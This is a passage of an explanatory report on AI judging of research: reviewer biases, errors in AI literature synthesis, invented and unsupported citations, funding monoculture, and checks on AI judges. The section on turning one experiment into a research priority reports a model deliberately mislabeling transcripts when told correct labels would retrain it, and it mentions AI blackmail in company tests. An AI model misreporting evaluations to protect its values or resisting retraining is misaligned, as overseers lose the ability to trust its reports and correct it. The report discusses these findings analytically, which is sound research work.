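A funder also has good reason to consider an applicant's record, because it is evidence of whether they can carry out a new experiment. It shouldn't affect the judgment of whether a finished experiment is sound. The funder risks counting the record twice if a famous laboratory's name raises a model's score for the idea and the funder then adds points for experience.

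Penalizing caution could do more harm than the unfairness to applicants. To be honest about a result that held for only two of five models, the student would need to warn that it may not apply to others. If such warnings lower a paper's score, authors will learn to leave them out, and people who later use the paper to judge whether a system is safe will trust the result too much.

### Human reviewers share these biases

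People are biased too. *Style over Substance?* cites an experiment in which academics gave lower ratings to abstracts in non-native-like English, even though the scientific content was the same. It also cites a study that found the medical journal *Stroke* was less likely to accept papers from countries where English is not the main language, even after the researchers adjusted for other differences. The AI reviewers in the October study may be fairer than people on this point.

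Baumann and colleagues answer that human biases vary between reviewers and partly cancel out, while one model's bias affects every paper it reads. Suppose half of all human reviewers reject any proposal in an unusual format, and the other half approve one in five. An applicant who sends such a proposal to five funds, each with a different reviewer, has a 41% chance of at least one grant (1 − 0.9⁵). If all five funds use the same model and it rejects unusual formats, no applicant who sends such a proposal will get a grant.

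This argument is weaker for biases that most people share. If nearly every reviewer favours famous universities, adding reviewers won't remove the bias. A single model's bias is also easier to measure and correct, because researchers can show it two versions of thousands of papers, whereas a person would remember having read the first version.

But authors can run the same tests. Once they find wording that raises a model's scores, they can use it in every proposal the model reviews. The abstracts that Li, Zhang and colleagues tested often got higher scores from other models too.

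## Are AI summaries of the literature faithful?

An AI-written account of the literature can mislead people even when no author has tried to influence the model. Literature synthesis takes five steps. A system searches for sources, selects some of them, summarizes each one, combines the summaries into conclusions and adds citations. Each step has a typical error, and some of these errors are much easier to notice than others:

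| Step | Typical error | Can a reader detect it from the finished text? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The search misses a relevant source | No, unless the reader already knows the source |
| Selection | The system finds a relevant source but leaves it out | No, for the same reason |
| Summary | A condition disappears or a finding changes | Rarely, without opening the source |
| Combination | Mixed evidence becomes a firm conclusion | Sometimes, from words such as "proves", but usually only by reading several sources |
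| Citation | The reference doesn't exist, or doesn't support the claim | A quick search exposes an invented reference, but someone has to read a real one |

Omissions are the hardest errors to detect. A reader who looks up all twelve references in an answer may still not learn that a thirteenth paper contradicts them.

### An early test of the whole process

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches 45 million open-access papers, drafts an answer, criticizes the draft and searches again for anything missing. GPT-4o without a search tool invented between 78% and 90% of its citations, while OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts.

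Sixteen scientists compared AI answers with 108 answers written by doctoral students and postdocs, who had spent about an hour on each. The scientists preferred OpenScholar's answer to the human one 51% of the time when OpenScholar ran on a small model and 70% of the time when it ran on GPT-4o. They preferred answers from GPT-4o without OpenScholar 31% of the time.

Length probably explains part of this result. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*, answers from the two versions of OpenScholar averaged 706 and 1,447 words, compared with 424 for the experts, and the scientists mainly valued the extra breadth and depth. A scientist comparing two answers can easily see that one covers more, but not that both have left out an important study. When *Nature* published the study in February, Nature Asia (2026) reported that the researchers do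 not think such systems can fully automate literature synthesis. The models they tested are now two years old.

### Finding and choosing sources

The strongest results for AI systems come from medicine, where systematic reviews follow written rules about which studies to include. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* tested the otto-SR system on 32,357 search results from five published reviews. otto-SR kept 96.7% of the studies that belonged in the reviews, compared with 81.7% for human researchers working in the usual way. Both rejected about 98% of the studies that didn't belong.

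The system then repeated 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for its careful medical reviews. It wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found a median of two eligible studies that the original reviewers had probably missed, according to the abstract that infoDOCKET (2025) reprinted. Human reviewers also miss studies, and a model can find some of them.

These tests mostly measured selection, because otto-SR chose studies from existing database search results. They also depended on clear selection rules. A medical reviewer can ask for randomized trials of one drug in adults, but alignment researchers may disagree about whether a paper on sycophancy is relevant to scheming. Writing the review may also be harder than choosing the studies, as Zou, Kim and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap* after testing models on two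 questions about liver disease.

Retrieval depends on choices that users rarely see. For each keyword, OpenScholar retrieves the ten most-cited matching papers from one of its databases, and it also uses citation counts to help rank passages. This helps it avoid obscure, poor work, but it could also miss a paper posted last month that refutes a famous result, because that paper will have almost no citations.

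### Summaries of a single paper

Current models seldom make false statements when they summarize one paper. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found no invented or distorted information when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave 75 answers to questions about papers on microbes and cancer. The models tended to leave out the same things, though, so asking a second model to check a summary may not reveal what is missing.

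The mistakes that remain can be hard to spot. In one example from *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), a paper reported that self-preference raises a model's scores for coherence and conciseness, but Gemini's summary replaced these with informativeness and faithfulness. Both versions sound plausible, so someone designing an LLM judge could easily act on the wrong one.

A more common problem is that a summary makes a finding sound broader than it was. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as generalized if it did any of the following:

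- described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- used the present tense, which extends a result beyond the people studied
- recommended an action

Only 20% of the 100 original medical abstracts contained such a conclusion. The models' summaries of them contained one much more often, and asking the models to avoid inaccuracies usually made this worse:

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
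|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a journal's readers. The odds that a summary contained a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'. For example, if 40% of the experts' summaries had contained one, about 76% of the models' would have.

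The definition is strict enough that changing "the drug reduced pain" to "the drug reduces pain" counts as a generalization, although many readers would hardly notice the difference and the broader claim may be true. The results varied greatly between models, and the Claude models did not generalize significantly more than the original abstracts. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models.

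### Combining many papers

Most errors seem to arise when a system combines sources. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan et al., 2026) examined three open-source research systems in which several AI agents pass notes to each other, and compared sentences from each agent with the material it had received. In one system, MS-Agent, the agent that summarized one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% of its sentences. The agent that wrote the chapters of the final report made mistakes in 61.6%, although it ran on a stronger model.

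These figures count missing or incomplete citations as well as false statements. In Nvidia's AI-Q, another of the systems, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the agent that assembled them. About 31% of that agent's errors were statements its material did not support, and the rest were citation mistakes.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested whether newer systems draw conclusions that are stronger than their evidence. For each main conclusion in a report, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support and another for limits and counterevidence. A judge model then compared the conclusion with their findings and scored it from 1 (faithful) to 5. A score of 3 or more meant the conclusion was materially misleading.

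On questions about AI research, 27% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Some conclusions left out the conditions under which a result held. Others relied on the assumption that methods tested separately would work together. The models were especially likely to give overconfident answers when asked which of two approaches was more promising.

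These percentages may be too high. When a person scored a sample of the conclusions, they agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. The test also can't detect when a report omits important studies, because it compares each report only with the documents it cites. A report that cites only studies on one side of a debate could get a perfect score.

One reason for the overconfidence is that the systems often cite papers they have not opened. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, about a short paragraph. An excerpt that short may leave out a warning that an experiment covered only two models.

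Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence. The share of misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Supplying only the documents or only the instructions helped much less.

### Making open questions sound studied

A synthesis can also exaggerate how much earlier researchers have done. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions from papers newly accepted by a conference on language models. The papers appeared after the models were trained, and Zyskind kept them out of the search results, so the models should have concluded that the questions were open.

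GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied when it had to answer yes or no, but it said so plainly for only 8% in ordinary answers. There, it usually acknowledged that the question was open but described related work as having covered most of it. The other five systems, from OpenAI and Anthropic, showed the same pattern, with gaps of at least 30 percentage points between the two rates. In a comparison of 22 models, the more capable ones judged the questions more accurately but had larger gaps.

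The answers often exaggerated what individual papers had done. The six systems described 43 cited papers as answering a question almost completely, and 34 of those descriptions were wrong. The models caught 31 of the 34 mistakes when Zyskind had them check each paper separately.

Some of this caution is useful, since researchers need to know about closely related work. Zyskind had other AI models read the answers and decide whether to pursue each project. They almost never recommended dropping one, but they were much more likely to call for an explanation of what the project would add after an unclear answer (84%) than after a clear one (23%). A grant proposal that seems to add little may lose to one that seems to add more, even if nobody thinks its question has been answered.

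Zyskind largely fixed the problem by building each answer from the model's own yes-or-no judgement and its separate checks of the cited papers. With this method, Astra described 95% of the open questions clearly. Telling models to begin with their judgement helped much less, because their descriptions of earlier work still made open questions sound partly answered.

### Invented references

References to papers that don't exist are the easiest errors to prove, so there are good counts of them. GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025 and published a list of 100 confirmed fabricated references in 51 of them, about 1%. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found that roughly one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 contained at least two references that were probably fabricated.

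The second figure is higher partly because it includes likely cases and real titles with badly wrong author lists, while GPTZero listed only cases it had confirmed. Russinovich and colleagues found that invented references usually accounted for less than 1% of all references, so neither figure means that they are common.

Invented references quickly became more common in natural language processing research. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three major conferences in 2024 and 2025, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference.

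In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in four large collections of papers, covering fields far beyond machine learning. Some references match no known work because of ordinary typing errors, so the researchers counted only the increase since language models became widely available. They estimated that authors added 146,932 invented references to these collections in 2025. Among biology preprints that later appeared in a journal, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published version.

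In a statement published by Fortune (2026), NeurIPS replied that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper, since an author may only have asked a model to format a real one. That is a fair defence of an experimental paper, whose results come from its own data, but a weaker one of a literature review, because readers depend on the references to check its claims. There is also little excuse for leaving the mistakes in, since Russinovich and colleagues could scan a paper for about four cents.

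### Real references that don't support the claim

When a system can search, real papers that don't support the claims they are cited for are a larger problem than invented references. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 real references that three models cited in answers to biomedical questions. A judge model found that 37% fully supported the claim, 47% partly supported it and 16% did not support it. A second judge found that 11% did not support it. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support elsewhere in some papers.

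Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found a similar problem with 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the leading companies' models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the cited page supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. Someone who only checks that a few links work would therefore be too confident in the claims.

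When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Opus 4.6. Their method probably exaggerates the problem, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even those the writer may not have meant it to cover. But the links still worked and led to relevant pages at every limit, so a reader would have had no obvious sign of the decline.

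### From one experiment to a research priority

These errors matter most when people use a summary to decide what to study next. Lynch and colleagues' experiment on labelling transcripts shows how this could happen. The first row below gives their result. The other three are made-up examples that no model or funder wrote.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Actual result | In one task with 18 transcripts, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of its responses after researchers told it that the correct label would help train future models not to refuse. |
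| Constructed summary | Claude models mislabel transcripts to protect their values. |
| Constructed synthesis | AI systems falsify safety evaluations to avoid retraining. |
| Constructed priority | Funders should first support ways to detect AI judges that sabotage evaluations. |

The constructed summary omits the task and what the researchers told the model. The synthesis then extends the claim to all AI systems, although models from other companies made far fewer errors on these transcripts. A reader who checked the reference would find a real report on the right subject, and would have to read about the experiment itself to see the problem.

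Putting sabotage detection first could lead a funder to overlook a cheaper and more useful project. A stricter definition of the label greatly reduced the Claude models' errors, so testing how far clear definitions help judges from several companies would be valuable. A funder who believes that AI systems in general falsify evaluations might see that test as a minor question about wording. Sabotage detection may still deserve money, but this result does not show that it should come first.

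A summary can overstate a reassuring result in the same way, with worse consequences. Leike reported that Claude's blackmail rate in Anthropic's own tests fell to almost zero after the company added training data aimed at reducing blackmail. A summary might read, "Safety training has eliminated blackmail by AI models." A funder who believed this might reject a project to look for blackmail in situations the training did not cover, where any remaining problem would probably be.

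*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) distinguishes claims that a model behaved a certain way once from claims that it will do so again. One good example is enough to support the first kind of claim, but the second needs evidence from other prompts, tasks and models. A summary can turn the first kind into the second by changing a verb from past to present tense.

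The papers being summarized can also make such claims. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts from studies testing particular language models state conclusions about "AI" in general. An accurate summary of one of those abstracts would still be too broad. Models might also be poor at catching the problem, since *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated unqualified scientific claims higher than either experts or laypeople did.

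### Alignment research on forums

These evaluations mostly used questions from medicine, general science and machine learning. Alignment research is harder to cover because much of it appears only in forum posts. OpenScholar would miss nearly all of these posts, since it draws on academic papers and limits its web searches to sites such as arXiv and PubMed. A general research agent can search forums, but forum posts are harder to assess and summarize. A post has no formal citation count to show its importance, its author may revise it after publication, and the best objection to it may be in a comment.

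To measure how well a model covers this literature, researchers would need questions whose answers depend on both papers and posts. For each question, alignment researchers with different views would list the sources that a good answer must include and the main limits of each result, such as which models and prompts were tested. Some questions should draw on posts whose authors later changed their minds, to see whether the model reports the old position.

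Each model would answer every question twice, first by searching for sources itself and then with all the listed sources supplied. A model that uses a post only in the second answer has a search problem, and one that omits it from both has a selection problem. The researchers would then count how many of the listed limits appear in each answer, with separate totals for papers and posts.

The experts' lists would have gaps too. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count animals they cannot all catch, and their method works here. Suppose the experts find 50 relevant sources, the model finds 60, and 40 appear on both lists. The model has found 40 of the experts' 50, or 80%. If its 60 sources are also about 80% of everything relevant, the total is

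50 × 60 / 40 = 75

Together, the experts and the model have found 70 different sources, so about five are probably still missing.

This calculation assumes that the two searches are independent. If both follow citations from well-known papers, both will miss posts that nobody cites, and the estimate will be too low. One search should therefore start somewhere else, for example by going through a forum's archive month by month.

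## Would shared AI tools narrow what gets studied?

If most funders rank proposals with the same model, one ranking replaces many separate judgements, and the topics ranked highest get more money and more papers. The next model is trained on those papers and retrieves them in literature searches, so it may rank the same topics even higher.

The strength of this loop depends on how much a topic's popularity affects its ranking. Suppose two equally valuable topics start with 55% and 45% of the papers. If each new round of funding matches the latest shares, the split stays the same. If funding is proportional to the squares of those shares, the larger topic gets about 60% of the next round, then 69%, then 83%. A model that rewarded novelty would counteract this, but the models tested on TASTE gave novelty little weight when choosing.

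### Five funders and one ranking

Suppose a sound but unusual proposal has a 30% chance at each of five funders. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one backs it is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

If all five funders follow one ranking, the chance of at least one offer is 30%. The average number of offers is 1.5 whether or not they share a ranking, but with a shared ranking the applicant gets either five offers or none, and the project needs only one. If one of the five kept using its own reviewers, the chance of at least one offer would rise to 51% (1 − 0.7²).

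Independent funders also let more bad proposals through. A proposal with a 5% chance at each of five such funders has a 23% chance of at least one offer, compared with 5% if they share a ranking. This tradeoff is reasonable if a bad grant only wastes money, but not if the project is dangerous.

So far the shared ranking has been no more accurate than the separate ones. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that sharing a ranking can do harm even when it is more accurate. In their model, two firms hire from the same candidates, one after the other in random order. Each can use its own ranking or a more accurate shared algorithm. They proved that, under two conditions, there is always a level of accuracy for the algorithm at which each firm gains by using it, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither used it.

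One condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each list's top choice is still better on average than its second choice. The other is that the firm choosing second does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking.

A simplified example with grants shows how this happens. Two funders can each support one project, and there is one excellent proposal among many ordinary ones. A funder's own reviewers have a 50% chance of spotting it, and a shared model has a 70% chance. If the reviewers or the model miss it, they rank it too low for funding.

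| | Chance that each funder gets the proposal | Chance that somebody funds it |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own reviewers | 37.5% | 75% |
| One uses the model | 52.5% with the model, 32.5% without | 85% |
| Both use the model | 35% | 70% |

Each funder does better with the model whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up worse off than if neither had. The field does best when only one of them uses it.

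A shared ranking is still better if it is accurate enough. In this example, the model would need more than a 75% chance of spotting the proposal to beat two independent sets of reviewers. To match the five funders above, it would need an 83% chance of backing the unusual proposal. The 2026 paper *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* puts an upper limit on the possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. But Kleinberg and Raghavan's model covers a single round of hiring, so it leaves out how one round of funding shapes the papers the next ranking draws on.

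### AI use and the range of topics

The best-known evidence of narrowing comes from the natural sciences. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; final version in *Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which papers used AI, and its labels closely matched those of human experts. They used another model to represent each paper as a point in space, with similar papers close together, and measured how widely a sample of papers was spread.

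Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.8 times as many citations. But papers that used AI covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics than other papers. Papers that cited the same AI-assisted paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that many researchers work on the same popular result without building on each other's work.

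These are comparisons between groups, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, and any group of papers that share a method may cover a narrower range of topics. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) partly tests the second explanation. In most fields, the share of papers on the five most common topics was about 20 percentage points higher among AI papers than among others, while papers reporting other methods showed no such concentration. However, "other methods" covers many different techniques, so the comparison is uneven.

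Most of the AI in Hao and colleagues' sample was also older machine learning used to analyse data. The study left out computer science and mathematics, and it provides little evidence about what happens when language models choose which research to fund.

Whole fields have not clearly narrowed since language models became popular. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, measured how much the vocabulary of papers overlapped in 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025. Topic diversity was flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the decline began well before 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021. The wording of biomedical papers became much more alike after 2022, mostly because journals adopted similar formats. Most of that change disappeared when the researchers removed 105 standard phrases about matters such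 as licences and authors' contributions.

The two studies can both be right. AI papers made up only 0.75% of Hao and colleagues' sample, so they could be narrower than other papers without visibly changing a whole field. Bekkerman and colleagues' measure may also miss moderate changes, because two randomly chosen papers already share so little vocabulary.

### Do language models suggest a narrower range of ideas?

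Experiments in which models generate research ideas give more direct evidence of narrowing. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, using five language models and five ways of organising them into research agents. For each idea, they supplied five related papers and asked for something new.

The agents' ideas were less varied than human papers in the same areas, with an average difference in meaning of 0.554 compared with 0.599, a gap of 7.5%. Mixing models did not close the gap, as ideas from two different models were still only 0.570 apart. About 90% of the ideas used a method that was absent from the starting papers, but only 10.5% addressed a new question. If alignment researchers took their ideas from such agents, they might get many new methods for problems they already study, such as detecting lying,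 but few new problems to study.

Four of the five models were fairly small, but the strongest, GPT-5.4, produced the least varied ideas. Part of the gap may come from the setup, because an idea that combines five papers will tend to fall somewhere between them.

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared the kinds of research ideas that people and models produce. They identified earlier work that had probably inspired each of 11,683 published papers, then asked nine models for a new idea based on the same work. Of the human ideas, 12% started from a need to connect separate lines of research, compared with 47% to 64% of the models' ideas. People more often replaced one faulty part of a method or separated two things that others had confused.

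Longer reasoning made this worse in both models tested, raising the share of connecting ideas from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The prompt asked for gaps across the papers, which may have encouraged such ideas, but other wordings gave the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas were as specific as the human ones, so a funder reading a single proposal would have no reason to suspect that its source produces a narrow range of ideas.

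Training can reduce this narrowing. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B to explore unfamiliar options, after which its ideas covered the equivalent of 1.4 more research styles out of seven. Varied starting points also kept Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents from converging. But research directions also have to suit the people who will pursue them. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) found that a direction written for one researcher usually fitted others much less well. Even so, when Claude Haiku suggested one direction to each of 24 researchers, four of them received repeated ideas.

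### Mistaking many results for a wide search

Researchers might not notice the narrowing. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue that AI tools could create a monoculture of knowing, in which questions that suit the tools crowd out the rest. They argue that the tools could also create a monoculture of knowers, in which one model's point of view replaces those of many people and scientists wrongly believe that the model has none.

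"Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research" (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) warns of an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists believe they are testing every kind of hypothesis but are testing only those that AI tools can handle. An alignment funder looking at thousands of AI-sorted papers and hundreds of new methods could easily make this mistake, because the list wouldn't show which questions were missing.

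Messeri and Crockett describe what could happen, but they did not measure how common the illusion is among scientists. They cite experiments in which people who had looked up explanations online overestimated their own understanding. These experiments support their argument only indirectly, because believing that one understands a subject is different from believing that a field has covered it.

Nesseler (2026), in *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, describes a possible example of AI reducing the range of views in peer review. As a guest editor, Nesseler chose two reviewers for their knowledge of theory. Both wrote mainly about statistical methods, followed a similar structure and finished by asking for more on ethics, which the paper already covered. Nesseler suspected that both had used AI but could not confirm it.

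### The pull towards measurable problems

AI agents do best when they can try something, see a score and try again. This makes research cheaper and faster when its progress can be scored, so researchers may do more of it even if other questions matter more. Hao and colleagues found signs of a similar effect in the natural sciences, where AI use was concentrated in topics with plenty of data and had almost no relation to a topic's funding priority or earlier impact.

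Making measurable research easier could instead make the remaining work more valuable. Suppose a safety assessment is sound only if both its experiments and the argument applying them to a more powerful system are right. If each has an independent 50% chance of being right, the assessment has a 25% chance of being sound. Agents might raise the chance that the experiments are right to 90%, which would raise the assessment's chance to 45%. Adding ten more percentage points for the experiments would then raise it to 50%, while adding ten for the argument would raise it to 54%.

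A funder who thinks this way would move money towards the argument as agents took over the experiments, which is where Anthropic's researchers hope people will shift their time. A funder who counts papers or benchmark gains would do the opposite. Whether shared tools shift research towards argument or experiments therefore depends largely on what funders and employers reward. Published safety research already relies heavily on scores. Silva and Oduro (2026) found in *Whose Safety?* that 94% of safety papers at ten AI conferences used automated metrics, while about 1% studied people.

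### How the mix of alignment topics has changed

Silva and Oduro's data also show which safety topics grew between 2020 and 2025. Two language models classified 69,290 conference papers by title and abstract and identified 2,182 as safety research. Interpretability (the study of models' internal workings), red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72% of the safety papers.

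| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Interpretability and understanding | 56% | 33% |
| Attacking, constraining and evaluating models | 18% | 60% |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% | 0.6% |

Agent foundations, the theory of how idealised agents reason and act, stayed roughly the same size while the rest of the field grew about 45-fold. Its share of papers therefore fell from 17.6% (six of 34) to 0.6% (about eight of 1,282).

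Silva and Oduro are mainly concerned with whose harms the field leaves out. Only 11% of the safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, and none named Black communities. This is partly because the definitions classed most work on social bias as ethics, not safety. Still, a model that learned from these papers what counts as safety research would be unlikely to rank such work highly.

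Which topics appear to have dominated depends on the definitions used. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a survey of 2,328 conference papers, found that adversarial robustness (making models resist misleading inputs) was the largest topic until interpretability overtook it in 2023. Silva and Oduro had put much of the robustness work in a separate category.

Conferences also miss a lot of alignment research. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* noted a continuing shift towards control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. Yet Silva and Oduro found only two control papers in six years, and the other survey found nine.

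Neither survey shows that AI tools narrowed the field. Many of the changes happened before language models could usefully rank research, and the spread of chatbots gave researchers good reason to study attacks on them. In AI research as a whole, *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) found that papers have concentrated on fewer topics since about 2012, probably because of the success of deep learning. These figures are most useful as a baseline for later comparisons.

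### How AI could widen the field

The five-funder example assumes that human funders judge independently, which probably overstates their independence. If all five ask the same two senior researchers, and a yes from either is enough, the unusual proposal's chance of funding falls from 83% to 51%. If they all ask the same one, it falls to 30%, the same as with a shared model. A model could also read every application from people no senior researcher knows, and it can search old papers that nobody cites.

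AI agents also make unusual projects cheaper to try. Suppose a strange idea has a 5% chance of working and a pilot study costs $50,000. A fund with $100,000 can try two such ideas and has about a 10% chance of at least one success. If agents cut the cost to $5,000, the fund can try 20, and the chance rises to 64%. This works only if the pilots produce clear results, so it helps experimental research more than conceptual work.

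Some publication data fit this more hopeful view. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI tended to be more novel and more cited, although the results depended on how researchers used it. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) suggests that the evidence is mixed because using AI as a research method can open up new combinations, while using it to frame and write papers makes familiar ideas easier to repeat. Bekkerman and colleagues found that computer science author teams in Asia grew faster after 2022, which may mean that language models are helping more people take part in research published in English.

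### Data that would decide between the two views

Funders could test for narrowing by recording what happens to proposals that several of them receive. If five funders each reject 70% of proposals, all five will reject 17% of them if their decisions are independent and 70% if their decisions are identical. Human funders will fall somewhere in between, because they agree about some of the bad proposals. The test should therefore compare the same funders' rate of unanimous rejection with and without a shared model.

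They could randomly send half of these proposals to a shared model and half to their own reviewers, while making the same number of offers in each half. If shared tools narrow the field, more proposals in the model's half will get no offers, and the winners will cover fewer topics. If AI widens access, the winners in that half will include more unfamiliar topics and first-time applicants. With about 175 proposals in each half, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 55% in the share of proposals that get no offers.

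In a separate test for the feedback loop, researchers could keep a fixed set of unpublished proposals that experts had judged equally good and have each new model rank them. If proposals on topics that had recently gained papers kept rising, popularity would probably be affecting the rankings. The experts would need to judge the proposals again each time, because a new result can make a topic more promising as well as more popular.

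A field that studies fewer topics may have dropped good ideas or bad ones. To find out which, experts could compare proposals that every funder rejected with those that barely won funding, without knowing which were which. If the rejected proposals were just as good and mostly on unusual topics, the shared ranking would be causing the field to lose useful work.

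## Ways to check AI judgement of research, and how well they work

A funder that uses an AI judge needs several kinds of check, because each catches only some errors. Scoring a proposal ten times reduces random error but not the model's biases. A second model may offset some of those biases, but neither model can score a paper that the search missed.

### Unstable scores

Random variation in a model's scores is the easiest problem to reduce. A funder can have the model score each proposal several times in separate conversations and average the results. The number of scores needed depends on the model. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had models review ten papers ten times each. Scores for the same paper typically varied by about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but by 1.24 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. To bring the typical random error down to 0.25 points, a funder would need to average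 four scores from GPT-5.5 or about 25 from Gemini.

A model that compares proposals in pairs should see each pair in both orders, though this doubles the number of comparisons it has to run. Suppose it gives proposal A a 60% chance of being better when A comes first and a 35% chance when A comes second. The average is 47.5%, so the model has no clear preference and a person should decide.

Averaging doesn't help when every reading is too generous. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested this with GPT-4o mini, a small and old model. Only about 42% of the variation in its single scores came from differences between papers, and the rest was mostly noise. By the standard formula, averaging five readings should raise that share to

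5 × 0.417 / (1 + 4 × 0.417) ≈ 78%

But when the researchers set the pass mark at 6, extra readings hardly changed the agreement between the model's verdicts and the real ones. Agreement stayed at about 0.05, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, because the model kept giving weak papers passing scores. When the researchers moved the pass mark so that the model rejected about as many papers as people had, agreement rose to 0.29, even with a single reading.

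The right pass mark can change whenever the developer updates the model, so Guo recommends that anyone who deploys an AI reviewer control which version they use and validate its pass mark. A funder could keep a private set of 40 old proposals and have each new version score them before it scores any live ones. At the AAAI-26 conference's price of under $1 per review, scoring each proposal five times would cost less than $200. The test would reveal a change in the model's standards, but not a mistake that every version makes.

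### Shared bias

Judges from different developers can correct each other only where their errors differ. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the errors of ten LLM judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs. That sounds low, but ten judges whose errors overlap this much provide only as much information as

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

independent judges. Adding more judges with the same overlap could never raise the figure above 1/0.21, or about 4.8. The overlap was even greater among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies, which fits the earlier finding of *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one AI system looked significantly better than another only because the calculation ignored the judges' shared errors.

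Switching to another kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with decision models, which are cheaper and faster, at grading work against set criteria. The LLM judges repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even with more reasoning effort. Passing work from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains. Some of the shared errors may come from questionable human grades, since a judge is marked wrong whenever it disagrees with the human grade.

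Biased judges can still be useful together if their biases point in opposite directions. *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, a paper under review at the new Alignment Journal, proves a general version of this. Suppose a proposal would help by *m* compared with doing nothing. One judge values it at *m* + *b* because it favours Anthropic's research, and the other values it at *m* − *b*. If both judges approve the proposal, both values are positive, so their sum, 2*m*, is positive and the proposal is better than doing nothing. However, the pair will block a good proposal whenever *b* is larger than *m*. If both judges are biased in the same direction, their joint approval doesn't guarantee that a proposal is worth having.

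Hossain and colleagues recommend testing the judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers. The results show which mistakes the judges share and which voting method works best, and the user should use them to choose a method before judging new work. This suits checking papers for factual errors, but it is harder to do for research proposals because experts often disagree about which ones are good.

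### Omissions

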